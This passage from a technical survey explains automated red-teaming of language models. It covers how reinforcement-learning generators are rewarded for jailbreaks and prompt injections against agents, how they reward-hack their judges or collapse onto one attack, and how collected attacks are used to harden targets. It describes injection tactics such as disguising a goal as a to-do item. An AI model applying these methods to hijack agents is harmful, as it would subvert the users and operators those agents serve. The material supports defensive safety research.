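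Another problem with ratings is that someone has to decide which rating counts as success. In *A Collaborative Multi-Agent Framework for Jailbreaking with RL-Based Dynamic Prompting*, Ikramullah, Lee and colleagues have a Llama 3 model rate each attempt for success, stealth, novelty, efficiency and impact. They rescale each rating so that the lowest value so far becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and mark an attempt as successful if its rescaled success rating is at least 0.5. If the raw success ratings so far run from 0 to 4 on a ten-point scale, an attempt rated 2 counts as a success only because no attempt has yet scored above 4.

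### A separate rule for every goal

A single general judge may not be possible for prompt injection. A reply in French is correct if the user asked for French, but a failure if a web page told the assistant to switch languages. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to write a separate rule for each goal.

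The team showed the model two example pairs and asked for 200 more. Each pair consisted of an instruction for the generator and a criterion for the judge. In one example, the instruction was to persuade the user to exercise daily, and the criterion was that the reply urges daily exercise. A language model was then asked whether the target's reply met the criterion, and the reward was the probability it gave to "yes". The team called this a rule-based reward, although the rule is a sentence rather than code.

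The rule depends only on the reply, so it doesn't identify where the advice to exercise came from. It works because the goals are unrelated to the user's request, and an ordinary reply should rarely meet the criterion by chance. If the user had asked how to get fit, a good answer would count as a successful attack.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo. The generator was about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, which might have made it refuse to write attacks. It trained on 4,664 examples that placed the injection in a web page. The team then tested it on 1,102 examples that had new goals and placed the injection in the result of a function call.

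For each goal, the generator also saw a simple example attack, which seldom worked unchanged. A second part of the reward, few-shot similarity, measured how close the new attack was to this example. The team converted both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and computed their cosine similarity, which is near 1 for similar texts. An S-shaped curve centered at 0.75 converted this value into a score, so that 0.55 gave 0.12 and 0.95 gave 0.88. Because the examples differ from goal to goal, rewarding similarity to them discourages the generator from writing the same attack every time.

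Even so, the generator tended to settle on a few tactics. The team therefore gave it five attempts at each goal during training. After each attempt it received a message stating whether the attack had worked and whether it was too similar to earlier ones. From the second attempt on, the reward included a diversity term,

1 − (similarity to the closest earlier attempt),

which the team rescaled within each batch. In one variant, they first removed from each embedding the part that lies in the space spanned by the embeddings of the goals. What remains should mostly reflect the style of an attack and not its subject.

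The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal, with the variation across three training runs. Higher diversity figures mean more varied attacks.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example attack | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Rule-based reward and few-shot similarity | 0.32 ± 0.10 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |
| Multi-step training | 0.42 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
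| Multi-step training, style only | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

The rule-based reward with few-shot similarity raised success from 0.02 to 0.32 with little loss of overall diversity. These averages are weaker evidence for multi-step training, since most differences between the trained generators are no larger than the variation between runs. The benefit of multi-step training is clearer within a series of attempts, where the multi-step generators' attacks grew more varied while the single-step generator mostly repeated itself.

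As in the Gopher experiment, the judge that supplied the reward was also used to measure the success rate, though here on goals the generator had not seen. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that a generator can score well by finding weaknesses in the judge. They have some anecdotal evidence that narrow rules reduce this risk, but they regard the problem as open.

### Rubrics and goals outside the training set

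Padmakumar and colleagues tested whether a generator trained on some goals could also pursue quite different ones. A large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, wrote five yes-or-no questions for each goal, phrased so that "yes" meant the target had done what the goal described. In the best setting, a successful attack earned a reward of 1, a failed attack earned 0, and an output from which no attack could be extracted earned −0.2.

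Most of the training goals concerned offensive content, such as insults and threats. The held-out goals were technical, such as getting the target to write malware or import software packages that don't exist.

| Generator | Training goals, new prompts | Held-out goals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 33.89% | 20.87% |
| Best on the validation set, trained against Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 29.35% |
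| Best of those trained against Qwen3-8B | not given | 37.8% |

The gain was 51 percentage points on the training goals and 8 to 17 on the held-out goals, but different judges graded the two sets. Qwen3-235B-A22B graded the training goals with the generated rubrics. Detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, graded the held-out goals, mostly by searching for patterns in the text. This change of judge makes the held-out gain more convincing, because a generator that had only learned to exploit its training judge would be unlikely to improve under such different checks.

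The size of the gain is hard to interpret because both the trained and untrained generators scored zero on some held-out goals, where the automatically written prompts had drifted away from what the detector looked for. In one case, the detector searched for an image link, but the prompts did not make clear that the target had to produce an image. Three passes over the data gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier.

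The team also compared two judges for use during training, the small model Qwen3-8B and the target itself. The target was generally the better choice. A model that fails to resist an attack may still judge the result well, because answering five narrow questions about a text is a different task. But the advantage may come from the judge's size rather than from self-judging. The other two targets, Gemma 3 12B and Mixtral 8x22B, are both larger than Qwen3-8B, and when Qwen3-8B was the target, the two judges were the same model.

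### Programs that check the outcome

If the system records an action, a program can check for it directly, as in the Gemini tests. In *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026), a larger agent has tools for tasks such as banking and email. A small attacker model without tools tries to talk the agent into an action it would normally refuse. A program checks whether the agent made the required tool calls with the correct arguments, or whether a sensitive string leaked. Training raised the attacker's success rate on the hardest held-out tasks from 1.7% to 67.0%.

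Such a check shows that the agent took the action, but not that its safety training had previously prevented it. If the agent had failed a task because it couldn't work out the right tool calls, the attacker could earn reward by giving clearer instructions. Nellessen and Kachman therefore recommend filtering out such tasks before training.

A program is a much weaker judge when it can only check for something loosely related to the failure. The malware detector in garak checks whether the reply contains code, because no simple program can decide whether code is malicious. When Padmakumar and colleagues used this detector directly as the reward, the generator learned to make vague requests for a script for security purposes. The target usually replied with some code, which earned full reward whether or not it was harmful. The detector also missed code in languages it had no pattern for, such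 as PowerShell. When the team used rubrics and many goals, they found no significant reward hacking of this kind.

### Unit tests with wrong expected answers

Programs have replaced the judge most fully in code testing. A unit test runs a program on an input and compares the result with an expected answer. A generator can learn to write such tests against another model's programs, but it usually has to supply the expected answer as well as the input, and that answer can be wrong.

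Suppose the program should return the median of a list, and the generator writes the input 1, 3, 5, 7 with the expected answer 5. A correct program returns 4 and fails the test, so the test reports a bug that doesn't exist even though the comparison worked as intended. A generator rewarded only for making programs fail could write wrong expected answers, which would make both correct and incorrect programs fail.

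The usual safeguard is a reference solution, a program known or assumed to be correct. A test is valid only if the reference passes it. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, call their method UTRL and give each set of tests the reward

λD + (1 − λ)V.

D is the share of candidate programs that fail at least one valid test, and λ sets its weight. V is the number of valid tests divided by the larger of the total number of tests and a minimum τ. If three of five tests are valid and four of six programs fail at least one of those three, D is 0.67. With τ at 10, V is 0.3. The minimum prevents the generator from earning a high V with a single trivial test, which would give a V of 0.1 instead of 1.

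The team alternated between training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote the tests, and training the model that wrote the programs. They measured the quality of the tests by using them to choose the best of 32 programs for each of 945 programming tasks. When Qwen3-8B wrote the programs, the one chosen using the trained model's tests was fully correct on 14.9% of tasks, compared with 13.3% for tests from GPT-4.1, 9.8% for tests from the untrained Qwen3-4B, and 20.3% for the dataset's own carefully verified tests.

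A test generator trained with a reference solution can still write invalid tests. The best generator in *ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gave the right expected answer in 74.42% of its tests, so a correct program would fail about a quarter of them. Only 36.99% of the tests were both valid and able to expose the bug in the program they were written for. If the buggy program also fails every test with a wrong expected answer, about 63% of the tests would appear to expose its bug, but only 59% of those would be valid. The generator still did better than GPT-4-turbo, which gave the right answer in 41.16% of its tests and exposed the bug with 23.38%.

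Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, show how much wrong answers matter when a tester picks, from N programs, the one that passes the most of K tests. Let α be the share of tests with a wrong answer, and let δ be the share that are valid and expose a given incorrect program, taking the program that is hardest to expose. If the tests are independent, at least one program is correct and δ is greater than α, the probability of picking an incorrect program is at most

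(N − 1) exp(−K(δ − α)²/2).

With 16 programs and δ = 0.37, keeping this bound below 5% takes about 790 tests when α is 0.25 and about 110 when α is 0.05.

A weak generator gets almost no reward if its tests must be valid and reveal bugs from the start. Xu and colleagues therefore begin by rewarding any test that agrees with the reference and isn't copied from the problem description. Once about 75% of tests meet this condition, a test must also make an incorrect program fail to be rewarded.

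They also compared test-based selection with a learned reward model that scores programs without running them. On TACO, a set of programming problems, each method chose among 16 programs from a 7-billion-parameter model. Before training, selection using the model's own tests found a correct program 18.67% of the time, compared with 24.87% for the reward model. After two-stage training, the rates were 35.35% and 31.11%, so running the programs worked better than the learned judgment only once the tests were good enough.

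Agreement with a reference program is also weaker evidence than it seems. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, point out that the reference may itself break the requirements. For example, if a function should sort a list without changing the original, but the reference changes it, a test based on the reference may preserve that error. A test may also check for something the requirements leave open, such as a particular order for items that count as equal, and so reject a correct program. A method that uses no reference program may still need trusted answers. Liang and colleagues give the example of CURE, which trains without reference code but relies on verified tests.

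*ACE* (2026) avoids wrong expected answers by having the generator write only inputs, which it then runs on several candidate programs. An input without an expected answer can reveal a crash or a disagreement between programs, but not which result is right. *RM-RF* (2026) replaces execution with a learned judge to save time. The judge predicts whether a test will run, cover more of the code and catch planted bugs. It was trained on labels from real executions, but its predictions can still be wrong.

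### Adding or multiplying reward terms

Most of these systems reward more than one property, and how they combine the rewards can change which tests the generator learns to write. For example, a tester might give success a weight of 0.7 and novelty a weight of 0.3.

| Test | Success | Novelty | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New but harmless | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Near-success | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

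Under the weighted sum, the generator learns more from the test that achieved nothing. Multiplying the two scores reverses the order.

A larger weight on success would also fix this example, but no fixed weight works throughout training. Early on, the near-success might score only 0.01 for success against a robust target, and the weight on success would then have to be about 0.99 for that test to come out ahead. Ikramullah and colleagues change the weights during training, but they favor novelty and stealth first and shift towards success and impact only later. This encourages exploration, but it also rewards harmless tests when successes are rarest.

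Multiplying the scores provides no training signal when every test in a group scores zero for success, because every product is then zero. Beutel and colleagues found multiplication the most effective way to keep the generator from neglecting any one property, but they kept the terms away from zero. Their penalty for long attacks, which they considered less important, ranged only from 0.5 to 1, so it could at most halve the reward.

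In a second experiment, on eliciting unsafe content, the same team averaged the scores of two judges in the success term, the rule for the specific goal and OpenAI's general moderation classifier. A reply that fully satisfied the classifier but had nothing to do with the goal could still score 0.5. The generator largely ignored the goal. With single-step training, 89% of attacks succeeded according to the classifier, but only 15% did under the goal-specific rules. With multi-step training, the share under the rules fell to 3%. The team mentions multiplying the two scores as an alternative but reports no results for it.

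Li and colleagues compared rewards more directly by training unit-test generators with different ones, leaving out the part of their system that searches for harder bugs. One reward added two scores, one for a correct expected answer and one for an input that exposes the bug when paired with the right answer. Another rewarded only tests that met both conditions, which is the same as multiplying two yes-or-no scores.

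| Reward | Expected answer correct | Input exposes the bug | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two scores | 44.67% | 62.56% | 30.07% |
| Both conditions required | 67.72% | 47.53% | 29.74% |

The share of usable tests was almost the same. Inputs that expose bugs tend to be unusual cases whose right answer is hard to work out, and the sum led the generator to write more of them and get more answers wrong. The stricter reward is still better for someone without a reference solution. If wrong answers always make the buggy program fail, 48% of the apparent bug findings are valid under the stricter reward and 35% under the sum.

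The reward in *David vs. Goliath* uses both operations:

(success + shaping) × penalties.

The success term is the program's verdict, 0 or 1. The shaping term, also between 0 and 1, is a language model's rating of how coherent the attacker's strategy was, regardless of the outcome. The penalties multiply the total by 0.5 if the agent refused at any point and by 0.4 if it ended the conversation, and they reduce it further for gibberish. Removing the shaping term lowered the success rate on the hardest held-out tasks from 67.0% to 58.5%.

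The formula can still rank a failure above a success. A failed attempt with a shaping score of 0.9 and no refusal earns 0.9, while a successful one with a shaping score of 0.6 and an earlier refusal earns (1 + 0.6) × 0.5, or 0.8. This can misdirect training, but it can't inflate the reported success rate, which depends only on the program's check.

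## Keeping the generated tests varied

Training a generator to maximize a reward does little to make it write more than one kind of test, however the tester combines the reward's terms. The Gopher generator that kept using the word "invisible" was an early case of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only one or a few kinds of output. Collapse is most harmful when the tests are used to harden the target, because training on thousands of copies of one attack may teach the target to resist only that attack.

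### Why training settles on one test

Suppose the recipe assistant fails 90% of the time when asked for a Greek dessert and 80% of the time when asked for a birthday cake or a hiking snack. A generator that divides its requests evenly among the three makes it fail 83% of the time, while one that asks only for Greek desserts makes it fail 90% of the time. The expected reward is a weighted average of the tests' scores, so it can't exceed the highest score. The generator that maximizes expected reward therefore uses only the top-scoring test, and the tester never learns about the other two weaknesses.

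If several tests tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal, but training tends to lose the mixture anyway. Take a simplified generator that picks whole tests, where each test has an adjustable number z and a probability proportional to e^z. The policy gradient for the number belonging to test i is

π_i (r_i − r̄),

where π_i is the test's probability, r_i its score and r̄ the average reward. Suppose two tests always succeed, all others fail, and the generator writes the first test 20% of the time and the second 5%. The average reward is 0.25, so the gradient is 0.15 for the first test and 0.0375 for the second. The first test was already four times as common, and the update widens the gap although neither test is better. Once every test in a GRPO group succeeds, the scores no longer push the generator to look elsewhere.

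If early luck decides which test a generator settles on, different training runs should produce different tests. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern for RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection generator trained with GRPO. Each run tended to converge on one attack pattern for all its goals, but runs with different random seeds could converge on different patterns. In one run, the generator only added fixed sentences before and after the goal, so a tester could have used that template without the generator. Training several generators is thus a simple way to get some variety, but it takes a lot of compute.

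### Sampling in proportion to reward

A different objective is to write each test with a probability proportional to its reward. If three tests have rewards of 8, 4 and 4, the generator should write them 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are models trained to sample in this way. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, applied them to red-teaming with the reward

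R(x) = exp( E[log c(x, y)] / β ) · π_ref(x)^(1/γ).

Here c(x, y) is the judge's probability that the target's answer y is toxic, E averages over several answers to the same test, and π_ref is the starting model. The second factor favors natural-sounding text. The constants β and γ set how strongly each factor counts. Training minimizes

L(x) = ( log [ Z π(x) / R(x) ] )²,

where Z is a single number that the training program learns along with the generator's weights. The loss is zero for every test only if π(x) = R(x)/Z. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, Z has to equal the total reward of all possible tests.

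A GFlowNet with a small β is nearly a maximizer. If the judge gives two equally natural tests probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45, the generator should write the first twice as often when β is 1, but 1,024 times as often when β is 0.1. Lee and colleagues also expected a very small β to lead the generator to tests that exploit the toxicity classifier's errors.

When γ is 1 and the score is log c, the GFlowNet's target distribution is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The practical difference is that the GFlowNet loss is valid for any text, whatever produced it, so the program can train on tests from a stored history and on tests sampled with extra randomness. A rare success therefore stays in the training data instead of being discarded after one update.

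Even so, the method struggled against targets with safety training, where few tests succeeded. Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They kept every test from the first stage that passed a threshold for toxicity and another for naturalness, then went back to the starting model and trained it to imitate them. Each saved test counted equally, so the highest scorers could not dominate the training. The table shows the share of tests that drew a toxic answer from Gemma-2b-it, the model the generators trained against, and from three models that were not used to train the generators. Llama Guard judged toxicity both during training and for the Gemma-2b-it percentages.

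| Generator | Gemma-2b-it | Gemma-1.1-2b-it | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with KL penalty | 98.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 90.81% |
| PPO with variety rewards | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 11.57% | 12.28% | 6.20% | 43.64% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.16% | 77.16% | 29.98% | 66.63% |

The REINFORCE generator had the highest success rate on its own target, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt failed completely on nine of ten other models. Against Llama 2 7B, PPO with variety rewards produced more varied tests than the two-stage generator, with an average embedding distance of 0.85 compared with 0.68, but none of PPO's tests worked. This fits the argument in Auto-RT that a generator with no successes can improve only the other terms of its reward.

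The first stage was useful mainly for collecting tests. It produced 9,021 usable tests against Llama 2 7B, and a generator trained to imitate them succeeded 62.71% of the time. The first stage took nearly 42 hours, and the imitation training took about two more.

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) describe GFlowNets as notorious for unstable training and mode collapse, which noisy rewards make worse. Their version compares tests in pairs. The normalizing constant Z is the same for both tests in a pair, so it cancels and no longer has to be estimated. They also mask unreliable rewards and add a term that keeps the generator from getting stuck on gibberish.

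### Comparing tokens, wording and meaning

Most other remedies keep the maximizing objective and add a bonus for variety. They differ in what they compare.

**Token probabilities.** PISmith's entropy bonus works at this level. For one position in the text, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

where the sum runs over all tokens w. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of about 1.39, while one token at 97% and three at 1% give 0.17. However, a generator can raise its entropy by hesitating between "dessert", "pudding" and "sweet" while always asking for the same thing.

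The KL penalty also acts on token probabilities, and the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. Wen and colleagues removed it from RL-Hammer because even a coefficient of 0.01 noticeably lowered the generator's reward. The text stayed readable without it, probably because the generator started as a fluent language model. In RedRFT, Zheng and colleagues called the penalty essential, but removing it alone left the scores about the same. Scores fell only when they also removed LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and so limits how far the generator can change.

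**Wording.** Self-BLEU measures how much of a test's wording already occurs in other tests. It borrows BLEU, a score from machine translation. If p_n is the share of n-word sequences in the new test that also occur in an earlier one, the usual form is

BLEU = b · (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^(1/4),

where b lowers the score of texts that are shorter than the one they are compared with. The variety reward is the negative of this score. "Suggest a sweet dish after a Greek dinner" and "Suggest a sweet dish after a Turkish dinner" share 7 of 8 single words, 5 of 7 pairs, 4 of 6 triples and 3 of 5 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU of 0.71. "Which pudding would follow moussaka?" shares no words with either and scores 0, although it probes the same weakness.

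**Meaning.** Embeddings can detect that kind of paraphrase. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, treated variety as a problem of curiosity, a technique in reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching situations it hasn't met before. As MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains in its account of the work, a prompt the generator has already produced earns no curiosity reward. The method combines an entropy bonus with rewards for new wording and new meaning. In RedRFT's version, the reward for meaning is

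−Σ φ(x) · φ(x′),

where φ(x) is the embedding of the new test and the sum runs over a sample x′ of earlier ones. The reward for a test falls as similar tests accumulate, so a weakness that was worth exploiting early in training becomes less attractive later. Retraining the target against each successful attack has a similar effect.

However, this pressure weakens over a long run. According to *DiveR-CT* (2025), rewards for distance from past tests stagnate as the history grows. One reason is that new tests barely change the average similarity when the history is large. For example, if the generator starts repeating a new kind of test when the history already holds 10,000 others, a hundred repeats make up only about 1% of the history.

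A test's average similarity to the history can also be low even when the test is an exact copy of an earlier one. Suppose the history holds 99 dessert requests and one request for a packed lunch, and the generator writes the packed-lunch request again. If the new request has a similarity of 0.1 to each dessert request and 1 to the earlier packed-lunch request, the average is only 0.109. *DiveR-CT* therefore compares each test with only its nearest neighbors in the history, which gives an exact copy more weight in the score.

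### A like-for-like comparison

Published results for these rewards are hard to compare because small details of the training code affect the outcome. Zheng and colleagues built RedRFT to remove this problem. They ran five methods on one implementation of PPO, changing only the variety reward and the treatment of gibberish. One method had no variety reward, and another rewarded variety in the target's answers. The other three were Hong and colleagues' curiosity method, *DiveR-CT*, and CALM, which rewards unusual partial texts at every token instead of rewarding only the finished test.

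They graded each test by multiplying its toxicity score by a diversity score, and excluded gibberish. The diversity score was

−log ρ(x),

where ρ(x) is the density of the run's tests around x, so a test in a sparse region scores higher. They calculated it at the end of the run, because a test that looks new early on may turn out to be the first of thousands.

*DiveR-CT* did better than both the plain method and the curiosity method. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to how it penalizes gibberish. It raises the penalty only while the generator exceeds a set limit on gibberish, whereas the curiosity method always rewards cleaner text. CALM performed about as well as the methods that score whole tests. None of the five methods exceeded 0.5 on the combined score.

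A sixth generator, which used the diversity score itself as its variety reward, beat the curiosity method and *DiveR-CT* by a large margin. It had been trained to raise one of the two factors in its grade, so this result is less impressive than it looks. The comparison is also small. GPT-2, a model from 2019, was both generator and target, and no test was longer than ten tokens.

### Variety scores without new attacks

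Wen and colleagues show how easily a generator can satisfy a variety reward. They trained RL-Hammer separately with each of several such rewards and measured the similarity of the resulting attacks in several ways. In the table, lower similarity means more variety.

| Variety reward in training | BLEU similarity | Embedding similarity | Similarity by language-model judge | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
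| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Language-model judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

With the BLEU reward, similarity in wording fell almost to zero, and attacks still succeeded every time. The generator had changed capital letters and swapped words around the same core instruction. With the embedding reward, it put irrelevant questions in front of that instruction. For the recipe assistant, this would mean asking who invented the bicycle before every request for a Greek dessert. The added question changes the embedding of the whole text but not the reason the assistant fails.

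A second similarity measure sometimes reveals that the attacks only appear varied on the first. In the BLEU run, embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72, so the attacks became more alike in meaning as their wording diverged. But the irrelevant questions in the embedding run also led the language-model judge to rate the attacks as almost completely dissimilar. Combining BLEU and embeddings produced low similarity scores on all three measures in the table, and the repetition was apparent only from reading the attacks.

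These rewards all compare whole texts, so the generator can score well by reusing one technique and varying only the parts of the text that the attack doesn't depend on. A better reward would compare the techniques.

### Choosing among techniques that people have collected

One way to keep tests varied is to start from a list of techniques. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics for getting models to answer them, such as role-play or a fictional setting. An earlier method, WildTeaming, combines requests and tactics at random and tells an attacker model to write a test from each combination. Zymet and colleagues replaced the random choice with a learned one.

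The attacker model, Mixtral 8x7B, is not trained. The only trained part is a network with about 2,200 weights, which predicts whether a combination of requests and tactics will succeed. In each trial, the network calculates an expected reward μ and an uncertainty σ for 500 random combinations. The system then draws a random score for each from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and chooses the combination with the highest score. Uncertain combinations sometimes draw high scores, so they get tried too. The system never reuses a combination that has already succeeded. Because the network takes embeddings of the requests and tactics as input, one success also raises its predictions for similar combinations.

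A single setting controls how much weight uncertainty gets. The table gives results for 10,000 trials against Llama 3 70B, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

| How the system chose combinations | Successful attacks | Distinct requests among them | Average similarity of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 876 | 864 | 0.146 |
| Learned, more exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.152 |
| Learned, less exploration | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.240 |

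With less exploration, the system found five times as many successful attacks as random choice but only 22% more distinct requests that worked. The more exploratory setting found fewer successful attacks, but across a wider range of requests. The better setting depends on whether the tester wants many examples of a known weakness or a survey of weaknesses.

Llama Guard 2 supplied both the reward and these counts. Zymet and colleagues also ran a check with a different classifier and 400 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The system succeeded at least once within 150 attempts on 93.4% of the requests. However, the learned network can only select tactics that people have already collected, though the attacker may word them in new ways.

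### Rewarding new techniques

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a generator for using techniques it has not used before, without a predefined list of them. He, Wang and colleagues first tested whether a generator that finds more attacks also produces a better-hardened target.

Researchers ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against the same two models on 560 prompt-injection tasks and saved every attack that worked. They then trained each model to resist each collection of attacks, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised training. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith looked far better. It succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

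The team tested the hardened models on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, with three attacks the models had not trained on. One was a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. The others were a tree search and a genetic search, each with about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the number of those tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent. The last column is for attacks collected by PIPETTE's own generator.

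| Model and hardening method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The larger collection produced the weaker model in three of four setups. But the gap between RL-Hammer and PISmith is large only in the first row. In the other three, it is one or two tasks. Even the large gap, 19 against 11, is slightly less than two standard errors if the tasks are independent. The results are good evidence that more successes don't guarantee a stronger defense, but weaker evidence that they usually lead to a weaker one.

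The 40 tasks are also unrepresentative of AgentDojo as a whole, because the team chose tasks on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against the unhardened Qwen3-4B.

He and colleagues suspected that both generators had applied a few techniques to many tasks. In a related 2024 experiment, Lee and colleagues had trained copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse tests from different generators. The copy trained on the two-stage GFlowNet's varied tests held up best against the other reinforcement-learning generators, and none of the other copies could resist the GFlowNet's tests.

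To measure techniques, PIPETTE has a small language model read each successful attack and explain how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. One attack might present the user's task as already finished, while another might disguise its goal as an item on the agent's to-do list. The program converts each explanation into an embedding and learns a dictionary of 32 vectors that can approximately rebuild all the explanations from a few entries each. For a new explanation with embedding v, it finds the weights g_k that minimize

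½ ‖v − Σ g_k d_k‖² + λ Σ |g_k|,

where d_k are the dictionary's entries. The first term measures the error in rebuilding v, and the second keeps most of the weights at or near zero. Entries with large weights are the known techniques closest to the new attack.

Closeness between embeddings can still be misleading, so a larger language model reads the five closest techniques and rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the attack. Rescaling this rating gives an explainability score E, which is 1 for an attack made entirely of known techniques and 0 for one they don't explain. The technique reward is

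s (1 − E),

where s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Multiplying by s prevents the generator from earning this reward with strange text that doesn't work. Changing capital letters or adding an irrelevant question should leave E near 1 and so earn almost nothing.

Every 25 training steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary, keeping the old explanations and adding new ones that score below 0.5. Adding new explanations discourages the generator from finding one new technique and repeating it for the rest of training, and keeping the old ones discourages it from returning to earlier techniques. The generator also receives rewards for success and correct format. The program normalizes each of the three rewards separately within a GRPO group so that the yes-or-no rewards don't outweigh the graded one.

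The same measure gives some support to the suspicion about repetition. For successive points in training, He and colleagues built a dictionary from the attacks each generator had found by then, and checked how well it explained the unseen attacks that imitate chat formatting. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first 50 steps. PIPETTE's generator reached about 0.60. These scores depend on a language model's ratings of the explanations, which the team has not checked against human labels.

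As the table shows, training on PIPETTE's attacks led to the fewest hijacked tasks in all four setups. The technique reward may not be the only reason. PIPETTE's generator also found the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and broke the most tasks, 70.54%. It trained on 12 tasks per step, while each of the others trained on four, so over 250 steps it drew 3,000 tasks and they each drew 1,000. He and colleagues acknowledge the differences in size and sampling, and attribute the gap between RL-Hammer and PISmith only partly to repetition.

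An agent can also have a low hijacking rate because it has become less useful, since an agent that abandons every task is hard to hijack. After supervised training on PIPETTE's attacks, Llama 3.1 8B was vulnerable on only 2 of 40 tasks, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40.21% to 29.90%.

PIPETTE's own hardening method tries to avoid this. It trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the material it has just read contains instructions and whether the planned action serves the user's request. It also gives a separate reward for each token the agent writes,

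log p(token | told to ignore the injection) − log p(token | told to follow it).

This is positive for tokens that suit an agent doing the user's task and negative for tokens that suit a hijacked one. During training, the developer knows where the injection is and can calculate both probabilities. With this method, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before hardening, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 41.24%.

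The complete system also worked on larger models. On the same 40 tasks, the genetic search hijacked an unhardened Qwen3.6-27B 28 times and the hardened version twice. For GPT-OSS-20B, the count fell from 37 to 4. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks in these searches, so a stronger attacker or a larger budget might succeed on more tasks.

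## How a generator earns reward without finding a weakness

A generator can satisfy a variety reward by rewording one attack, and it can satisfy the success term without exposing the weakness the tester is looking for. This happens in four main ways, each of which needs a different fix.

### Four kinds of false success

In the first case, the judge labels a harmless answer a failure, as when the word search flagged a reply that declined to suggest baklava. Padmakumar and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded a generator for getting the target to put personal data into an image link. The target often filled in a placeholder because it had no personal data to leak. A tester can fix this by training the judge on labeled examples of the target's harmless answers, or by giving the target a made-up address and searching the link for that exact address.

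In the second case, the target fails, but not in the way the test was meant to cause. Suppose the goal is to get a recipe with nuts, and the assistant instead gives a nut-free recipe that leaves the chicken raw. The tester should record this failure under a different goal. If the generator gets credit for it under the nut goal, it learns to ask about chicken, and the measured success rate for the nut goal is wrong. The fix is to judge each test by a criterion for its own goal, as Beutel and colleagues did, and to give no credit for other failures.

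A generator can earn reward with an invalid test. For example, an owner might change the assistant so that it avoids nuts only when the user mentions an allergy, then test whether it recognizes nut allergies described in unusual words. If the generator writes a test that doesn't mention an allergy and the assistant suggests walnut bread, the judge correctly reports walnuts, but the assistant has behaved as intended. The judge can't detect this from the reply alone, so a separate check has to confirm that the test mentions a nut allergy. Similarly, a unit test is invalid if its expected answer is wrong, which can be checked against a reference solution. GPT-Red also uses validity checks. Copying may need a check too, since Padmakumar and colleagues found that a generator shown an example attack may learn to repeat it.

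The fourth case is a fault in the testing system. The assistant's server times out and returns an empty reply. If the judge is instructed to report a failure unless the reply suggests a nut-free dish, the empty reply counts as a success for the generator. The fix is to detect such faults before scoring, never count them as successes, and keep them out of training.

### Chance errors and learned errors

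A false success doesn't by itself show that the generator has learned to exploit the judge. Judges make some mistakes whatever the generator does, and these affect training much less than mistakes the generator has learned to cause.

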